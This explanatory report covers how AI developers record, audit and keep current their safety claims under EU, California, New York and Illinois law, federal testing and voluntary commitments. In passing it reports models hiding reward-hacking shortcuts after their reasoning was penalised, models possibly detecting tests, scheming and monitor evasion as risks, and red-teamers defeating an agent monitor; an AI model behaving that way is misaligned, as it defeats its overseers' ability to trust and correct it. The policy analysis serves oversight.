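# How AI safety claims and evidence are recorded, audited and kept current under law, voluntary commitments and market pressure

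## What it means to account for a safety claim

AI developers regularly make claims about the safety of their systems, such as that a chatbot will not help anyone attack a computer network, or that a new model is no more dangerous than the one before. Regulators, customers, insurers and the public have to decide whether to believe these claims, usually without seeing the test results or the inside of the system. To account for a safety claim, a developer writes down what it is claiming and why, lets someone else check the record, and keeps the record accurate as the system changes. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long worked this way, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have only begun to do so.

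A safety claim is a statement that a system, or a company's handling of it, meets a specified standard of safety under specified conditions. "Our assistant is safe" does not qualify, because it names neither the standard nor the conditions, so nobody could show it to be wrong.

### Claim, evidence, argument, scope

Suppose a company states that its assistant complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited cyberattack requests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would call this a claim, which it defines as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The evidence is whatever the company offers in support, such as test results, logs or expert judgements. Here it might be a test in which the assistant refused all 3,000 prohibited requests. The argument is the reasoning that connects these refusals to the claim.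 The scope is the model version, tools, users, safeguards and setting to which the claim applies. If the company gives the same model an internet connection it lacked in the test, the claim no longer covers it.

The argument is the easiest part to leave out, since a clean test result seems to need no explanation. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) divides a claim based on random tests into three smaller claims: the test oracle, which is the means of judging each outcome, is sound; the test procedure is sound; and the software tested is the software people actually use. It adds a side condition, that nothing else could have spoiled the testing, which needs its own evidence. For the assistant, the oracle is the person or program that reads a reply and decides whether it counts as compliance. A program that only searches for "I can't help with that" will pass a reply that contains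 those words and then supplies the attack code.

Evidence also has to discriminate between the claim and its opposite. Among the measures of this that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is one by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Strong evidence gives a clearly positive value, useless evidence gives zero, and evidence against the claim gives a negative value. The apology-hunting program would report no failures from a safe assistant and almost none from an unsafe but polite one, so a report of no failures has a value close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend filling in numbers, because judging each probability as low, medium or high provides most of the benefit. In their example, engineers had validated an oracle against the previous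 version of a system whose requirements had since changed "a little". Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby score that evidence at zero.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

This way of thinking comes from the safety case, a tool of safety engineering. A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence behind each step, for treating a system as safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Before that, and for a long time afterwards in other industries, assurance mostly meant following design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following rules led anyone to think about the whole system. In the 1970s engineers began to require an explicit argument connecting design and tests to safety, and in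 the 1990s they gave the argument a structure. Two notations from that period survive, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) and goal structuring notation (GSN). Both draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom, so that a sceptic can point to the branch that looks weak.

The idea reached AI policy in 2020. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the organisations followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and arguments. They pointed out that air passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. Their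 proposals included giving outside auditors privileged access and measuring exactly how much computing power a project uses. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

Four years later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applied the safety case to the most advanced AI systems, giving it four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The objectives are the addition, and they fix what "safe enough" means. In the paper's worked sketch, risk becomes unacceptable when the system has a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the system lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside attackers. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software; beyond that, the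 developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch purely as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, and a set of capability tests is plainly far from enough to establish a probability as low as one in ten million.

Not all safety engineers have welcomed AI researchers' use of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers adopted the name but left out much of the method. An engineering safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is scrapped, whereas the AI versions tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testing found nothing bad. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of choices made throughout development, not only because they passed test flights. Without the underlying risk management, a safety case can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document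 that rubber-stamps a decision. The criticism applies fully to the cyberattack claim above, which rests on testing alone.

### Tests, audits, certificates and the documents around them

People use the terms evaluation, audit and certification loosely. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and the company itself may run it. An audit is an independent party's examination of whether claims are true or standards are met, using non-public information where needed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each audit state an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Certification is a decision by someone with authority to grant a certificate or approval based on the evidence. In some industries, a regulator issues a safety certificate only once the argument in the safety case satisfies it. If the company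 tests its assistant with 3,000 requests, it is running an evaluation. An outside firm that goes through the company's logs to confirm the result, and to confirm that the tested version is the one on sale, is conducting an audit. A government body that then approves the assistant for use in hospitals because of that work is certifying it.

The documents differ mainly in what they cover. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks across all its most capable models. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which has been in force since July 8, 2026. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, safeguards and known risks. A safety case also concerns a particular system, but it has to argue for a conclusion, and if it relies on the company's framework, it must justify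 the framework too. Showing that a model stays below the company's own danger threshold proves little without an explanation of why models below that threshold are safe.

A risk report is a periodic assessment of a developer's overall risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judges to add significant risk. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues for this format over company-written safety cases, on the ground that publishing safety cases alone would badly affect what people believe. In practice the two formats have become more alike. The chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains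 most of what a safety case would. It sets out eight numbered claims, two of them with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations and an overall assessment.

### Recording, checking, acting, renewing

Accounting for a safety claim involves four separate jobs, whatever document the claim appears in. The first is to record the claim and its evidence, and the second is to check them. The third is to act on them by releasing the model, holding it back or adding safeguards. The fourth is to re-examine or replace the evidence when the system or its surroundings change. A company can do any of these jobs well and neglect the rest.

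METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows one organization checking a safety claim that another had recorded. METR, an independent evaluation group, worked from a private version of Anthropic's August report and a large amount of other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, which gave it some control over how much of METR's reasoning outsiders could read. METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

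The later jobs are harder to see from outside. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a public safety case from Google DeepMind. In it, the company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The case was among the better public examples, and the reviewers praised it as unusually explicit, but its argument was much better developed than its scope. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or whether it was a research exercise. The company did not define "severe harm", so they supplied their own definition (over $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident). "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment to one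 group of researchers or to Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company also did not explain what observation would invalidate the case, although it was working to strengthen some of the abilities that the model had to lack for the argument to hold.

### Who wants the record, and what happens if it is false

A governance regime is a source of pressure to document safety. The three regimes are law, voluntary commitments and the market, and they differ more in who enforces the documentation than in what it contains.

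Under law, a legislature or regulator demands the record, officials read it, and a court may read it later. A false record can bring a fine, the loss of a licence or a finding of negligence. Some nuclear and rail regulators must approve a safety case before anyone may build or operate. AI law is less demanding so far. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, from December 2, 2027 for one class of uses and August 2, 2028 for another. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

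Under voluntary commitments, the developer requires itself to account for its safety claims. Anthropic (2026) describes its scaling policy as "a voluntary framework". Anyone can read what the company publishes, but the penalty for a false statement is mostly embarrassment, unless a general law against misleading statements applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates frontier safety frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management now in use, and notes that no standardised external audits of them exist.

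In the market, the demand for an account comes from insurers, corporate or government buyers, or investors, who may keep the record private. A developer that makes a false statement can lose its insurance, contract or funding. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, favours using several such sources of pressure at once, because a company that isn't swayed by its insurance premium may still be deterred by the risk of a lawsuit.

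### One entry in a claims register

Safety claims are often scattered through long documents. A claims register is a maintained list of these claims that records each one's scope, evidence, checks, owner and conditions of validity. Few developers publish anything like this, but several recent proposals describe something similar. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would have authors submitting to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, include a "claim inventory" with the scope and uncertainties of each claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for researchers to state explicitly what a result does and does not imply, and which events should trigger an update.

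In Zhao's model, which is the most usable, a claim about an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as sending email) is auditable when it specifies four things before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The narrower, auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7, which requires prior approval naming the recipient and the attachment. The verdict can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. If the authorisation server's log is complete, one such email with no approval recorded there contradicts the claim. Zhao's worksheet also has a row for what even perfect records could not show, such as what the person who clicked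 "approve" had understood.

The cyberattack claim, filled in along the same lines for an invented company, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This assistant complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited cyberattack requests |
| Terms | "Prohibited": on the cyberattack list in the company's usage policy, version 3. "Complies": gives help that an attacker could use, even in part |
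| Version | Model 4.2, with the standing instructions of November 1, 2026 |
| Tools | Web search; a sandbox (sealed environment) for running code |
| Users and setting | The public, in English, through the company's own chat app |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse; filter version 7 on requests and replies |
| Test method | Testers draw 3,000 requests at random from a bank written by security specialists and send each once, in a new conversation, with tools and filter on. Two people grade every reply |
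| Decision rule | Fixed in advance: the claim stands if no reply complies |
| Evidence | 3,000 trials with no failure; full logs |
| Argument | The bank resembles what users send; the graders recognise compliance; the tested version is the one on sale |
| Date | November 9–13, 2026 |
| Owner | The company's head of safeguards |
| Checker | An outside auditor, who matched the version numbers and regraded 300 replies |
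| Validity conditions | Same model, instructions, tools, filter and policy list; no known method of getting past the filter; expiry on May 13, 2027 at the latest |

Validity conditions are facts that must remain true for the evidence to keep supporting the claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want every audit finding to state these conditions and to lapse automatically when one fails. This guards against evidence decay, the loss of support as systems, their surroundings and test methods change.

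Readers may trust a full table like this more than they should. It does not show that the assistant never complies, because 3,000 clean trials can miss a rare failure. It covers requests like those in the bank, but not requests in another language or attacks split into harmless-looking steps. It gives a rate per request, but an attacker can ask several thousand times and may need only one answer. The auditor regraded a tenth of the replies and accepted the company's grades for the rest. Nobody established whether the model behaved better because it could detect that it was being tested. The entry also does not show whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough, which depends on how much damage one compliant reply could do and whether the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere.

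## The case for legal duties to document and prove safety

The invented company in the register example had no obligation to keep its register, show it to anyone or disclose a bad test result. Suppose its 3,000 requests had drawn nine replies useful to an attacker instead of none. The company would lose customers by publishing that result but would lose very little by withholding it, because the people most likely to be harmed, such as patients of a hospital whose network goes down, never bought the assistant and can't take their business elsewhere. The case for a legal duty starts from this problem. Developers hold the evidence, but much of the harm falls on people who aren't their customers, so ordinary commercial pressure gives developers little reason to record or disclose it.

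Competition also discourages companies from reporting failures. A company that reports nine failures looks more dangerous than a rival that reports nothing, even if the rival never ran the test. Buyers could treat silence as a bad sign only if they knew which tests a careful developer should have run. A law that requires every developer to answer the same questions removes the disadvantage of being candid. California's legislature reasoned similarly in the opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). It acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised because not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

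Legislatures also have powers that customers lack. They can demand a record that a company would prefer to withhold, prescribe its format, fine the company for lying in it, and forbid contracts that stop employees from talking. But they can't compel a company to disclose evidence that doesn't exist. A duty to disclose, on its own, even rewards developers for not looking for safety problems, so the law's effectiveness depends heavily on whether it also requires testing.

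### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to test. It covers companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It has one set of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

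Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Under an annex, the documentation must include the system's purpose and version, how the provider built and trained it, signed and dated test reports, the risk management and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market and show it to national authorities on request. The minimum for the system's automatic logs is only six months, so an investigator who arrives two years after an accident may find the documentation but no record of what the system did.

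Even this law, the most demanding of those discussed here, leaves much of the checking to the company selling the system. For most stand-alone uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses conformity itself and signs a declaration. Biometric systems may need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated, particularly if the provider hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing assessment. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. Any "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider planned and documented at the start don't count.

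Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document training, testing and evaluation results. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, and share some of the information with companies that build on the model. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

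A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these mandatory duties. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time of release, explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must revise the report when it has reason to think that justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It keeps the records for at least ten years. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

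In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the Act through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27 according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists the deadlines that fell on December 2, 2026.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
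|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for generators sold before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

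The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national assessment arrangements, which made compliance costlier than expected. A provider that follows the standards will enjoy a presumption of conformity, as Data Protection Report (2026) explains. Opponents of legal duties can fairly point to these problems. A legislature can quickly vote to require proof of safety, but somebody then has to work out what counts as proof and train the people who will examine it. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

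### California's SB 53

SB 53 leaves most of the content to the developer, so it doesn't depend on assessors or standards. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

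That list does not include helping a human hacker, so the law would probably not cover the register's claim about prohibited cyberattack requests at all.

A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from using models in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

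Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every developer must list basics such as languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The developer's own framework explains when a modification is big enough to require a new report, so the company largely decides when it has to update its documentation.

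A model used only inside the company needs no transparency report, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

Incident reports go to the same office within 15 days of discovery. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

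- somebody steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this.

Only the last of these covers near misses. For example, SB 53 would not require a report if thieves copied a dangerous model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone.

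Voluntary commitments can't reproduce the law's ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not mislead about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. Only the state's Attorney General may sue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that violates the ban doesn't risk this fine.

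The statute gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or rerun its tests, so the Attorney General depends a good deal on insiders to learn of violations. A developer may not prevent employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that without outside verification the law will be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. It also argues that, because the law sets no minimum for what a framework must achieve, a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks and still comply. The second criticism is more serious, and the penalties make the problem worse. A company can be fined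 for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to prefer vague promises.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted California's template, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
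| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership disclosure | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York also nearly required audits. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, required an annual independent audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed it with an agreement to amend it, and complained in an accompanying memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls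 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the audit requirement.

New York also created an office that may matter more over time. It sits within the state's financial regulator, is funded by the large developers, and can write new rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Developers need the office's agreement to depart from quarterly reporting on internal use, whereas California lets the developer decide. If the 15-day or 72-hour reports prove useless, New York can ask for better ones without passing another law.

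Illinois restored the audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the only one of the three laws with this duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither auditor nor developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes material deviations from the law. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report and must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

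These audits answer the first complaint about SB 53 but do little to address the second. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors confirm compliance with the companies' own standards. An auditor in Illinois can report that a company tested its model exactly as promised, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether those tests were any good.

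### Trust but verify

SB 53 lets AI companies set standards that they then have to meet. The reasoning comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) develop it further in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. If policymakers act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because the companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify what the companies say, and later laws can draw on what everybody has learned.

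This is a sensible plan for a legislature that knows less than the companies it regulates, but California has so far relied more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. Its emergency office reviews incident reports and receives summaries, but it would be hard to tell from a summary whether a company had left out an unfavorable test. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois will require more verification from 2028.

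### Washington's unpublished test

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The main federal document is the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued on June 2. It directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not require a licence or preclearance.

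This has an advantage over the state laws because the government tests the model itself, while California reads the developer's summary of its own tests. It also has a political advantage. According to an essay in Just Security, the benchmark could provide the basis for a mandatory review if an administration ever wants one.

But few outsiders know what the test consists of. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised the framework, without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then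 declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Meanwhile, the government had shown that it could stop a release without any framework. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until July 1. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions amount to licensing. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

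The legal basis for applying export regulations to AI models looks weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the regulations as a strained fit, and another in Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government apparently acted because Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, with no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind the decision. For a developer, this is about the worst form a legal duty to prove safety can take, because the government uses its full power without stating what the developer has to prove.

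Congress may replace all of this, including the state laws. In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked it to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, bar states from regulating AI development and avoid creating a new rulemaking body. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft, released around the time of the June order, that would set up a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state laws. The Center for American Progress cites two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the elements the state laws share are already inspiring a possible federal bill.

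The states have prepared unevenly for federal preemption. All three would let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as strict as its own. That condition protects the audits only as long as Congress leaves states some authority over the matter. California's SB 53 expressly yields wherever federal law preempts it.

### When only the government can read the record

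Like the White House, some states keep information secret. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public records laws. There are decent reasons for this. The next attacker may learn what to try from a detailed incident report, and a developer could train its model to do well on a published benchmark without making it any safer. Companies may also report more frankly if their reports stay confidential.

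The costs of secrecy are less obvious. In September 2026, 28 organisations ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity asked the president to publish the federal framework. In their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that some portions may have to stay confidential, but argue that secrecy about the rest weakens public accountability, puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage against the large companies that have seen the rules, and leaves Congress to legislate without knowing what the government already does. Center for American Progress warns that if nobody can see how officials choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, they could choose one political party and not the other.

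Confidentiality also makes the evidence less reliable and less useful. Outside researchers find mistakes in safety tests by reading how the tests were run, and an agency with a handful of specialists is unlikely to find as many. Insurers and hospitals can't use test results they have never seen. A company might also reassure the public about a risk it has described differently to the state. The ban on false statements covers that, but only the officials who hold the confidential account can compare the two.

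The government could keep its test questions classified and still publish what ability the benchmark measures, what score makes a model "covered", who decides and what happens to a covered model. California's emergency office will produce a yearly report on incidents from 2027, but with the details anonymised and pooled. With only a few large developers and perhaps a few incidents a year, that may leave little information in the report.

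### Rules that age and arguments that need a reader

The standard objection to all these laws is that AI changes faster than legislatures can update them. Suppose a statute required every developer to send its model 3,000 standalone cyberattack requests and report the failures. Within a year, attackers might be splitting each attack into twenty innocent-looking steps, and a model that helped every one of those attackers could still pass the legal test.

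Safety cases are the usual answer because they put the burden of proof on the developer. The law states the required outcome, and the developer has to argue that its system achieves it. Buhl and colleagues contrast an outcome ("the system is safe enough") with a product standard, which concerns the design, and a process standard, which concerns the tests run. A safety case assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The developer chooses the methods that suit its system, so the duty can still apply when methods change. In the example, the developer would have to explain why single requests were still a fair test once attackers had moved on to twenty steps.

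A company would have to present its safety case to someone who understands the subject well enough to object and has the authority to refuse. Buhl and colleagues list building this capacity for review among the main obstacles. They cite critics who consider a good safety case hard to write and just as hard to review. Empirical evidence that safety cases work is scarce even in older industries, though most practitioners believe they do. A checklist is easier to review, because a junior official can tell whether a company has completed it.

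Much of the objection also doesn't apply to the state laws, because they prescribe hardly any tests. They set deadlines, retention periods, reporting triggers and the penalty for lying, none of which goes out of date when attackers change their methods. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is the part most likely to become outdated. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, the laws won't cover those models. California anticipated this and requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes.

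None of the three states requires a safety case. Developers must describe how they decide that a model is safe enough to release, but no state official is responsible for telling them if their reasoning is wrong. The EU's code comes closer, because the model report must justify accepting the risk, and the AI Office can demand more information and fine the company. If the AI Office used those powers in response to a weak justification, it would be acting much as a nuclear inspector does with a weak safety case.

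## The case for voluntary reporting by developers

On October 13, 2026, Google disclosed a mistake that only Google could have known about. During a training run, the company had accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning, the working that a model produces before it answers. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means earning a good grade without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), the shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%. However, the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the penalty had partly taught the model not to mention them.

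This matters well beyond Google, because developers often monitor models by reading their reasoning. A claims register should list "nobody penalised the reasoning during training" as a validity condition for any claim that depends on such monitoring. A regulator could have demanded the information only if it had thought to ask, and an outside tester with access to the finished model might never have guessed it. The argument for voluntary reporting begins with the fact that developers watch their systems being built and often find important problems before anyone else knows to look for them.

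The mistake was also fairly easy for Google to admit, because it supported the company's existing practice. Google presented it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A developer might be less willing to disclose an error it had not yet fixed, or one that cast doubt on a product already on sale.

Developers can also update voluntary commitments faster than governments can put legal duties into effect. The EU postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months because standards and assessors weren't ready, while Anthropic revised its scaling policy from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. Some voluntary checks also cover systems that the state laws barely reach. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents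 used inside the companies. METR published the study as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, two researchers, one employed by METR and the other by Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

Legislators can copy voluntary practices that work, as California did with safety frameworks. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI now supports the Frontier Act, a House proposal that would require developers to accept outside evaluators.

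### Candour and the company's lawyers

In the earlier example, an invented company's assistant gave an attacker nine useful replies. If a failed test can become evidence of a violation, the company's lawyers will want to hear about the test before anyone runs it. They may suggest a smaller sample, a narrower definition of "complies", or a spoken briefing instead of a memo. If an engineer writes "I think the filter is broken", that note could be used against the company in a lawsuit. When reporting is voluntary, the company can publish the nine failures, explain what it has fixed and admit what it still doesn't understand, without conceding that it broke a law. It may lose some customers, but it has less reason to avoid looking for failures.

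METR favours more disclosure, but in a June 2025 note on what developers should share, it acknowledged that disclosure could discourage developers from discovering risks, according to the summary in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. As a remedy, METR suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

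But voluntary reports can also matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable and not merely by what was common. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was found at fault for not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. A court could similarly find an AI developer at fault for not following a published safety standard, even if most developers didn't follow it. The paper also argues, mainly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, that thorough records can reduce a careful company's liability by showing that it took care.

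So lawyers have reasons both to recommend good records and to fear them. The candour argument is most persuasive for hunches, disagreements and half-understood results, which a company can easily leave unwritten, and much weaker for a finished test with a pass mark. A law can require the company to publish the count of nine without requiring it to publish every worried email that came before. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith already gives some protection to honest mistakes.

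### From a danger threshold to a published report

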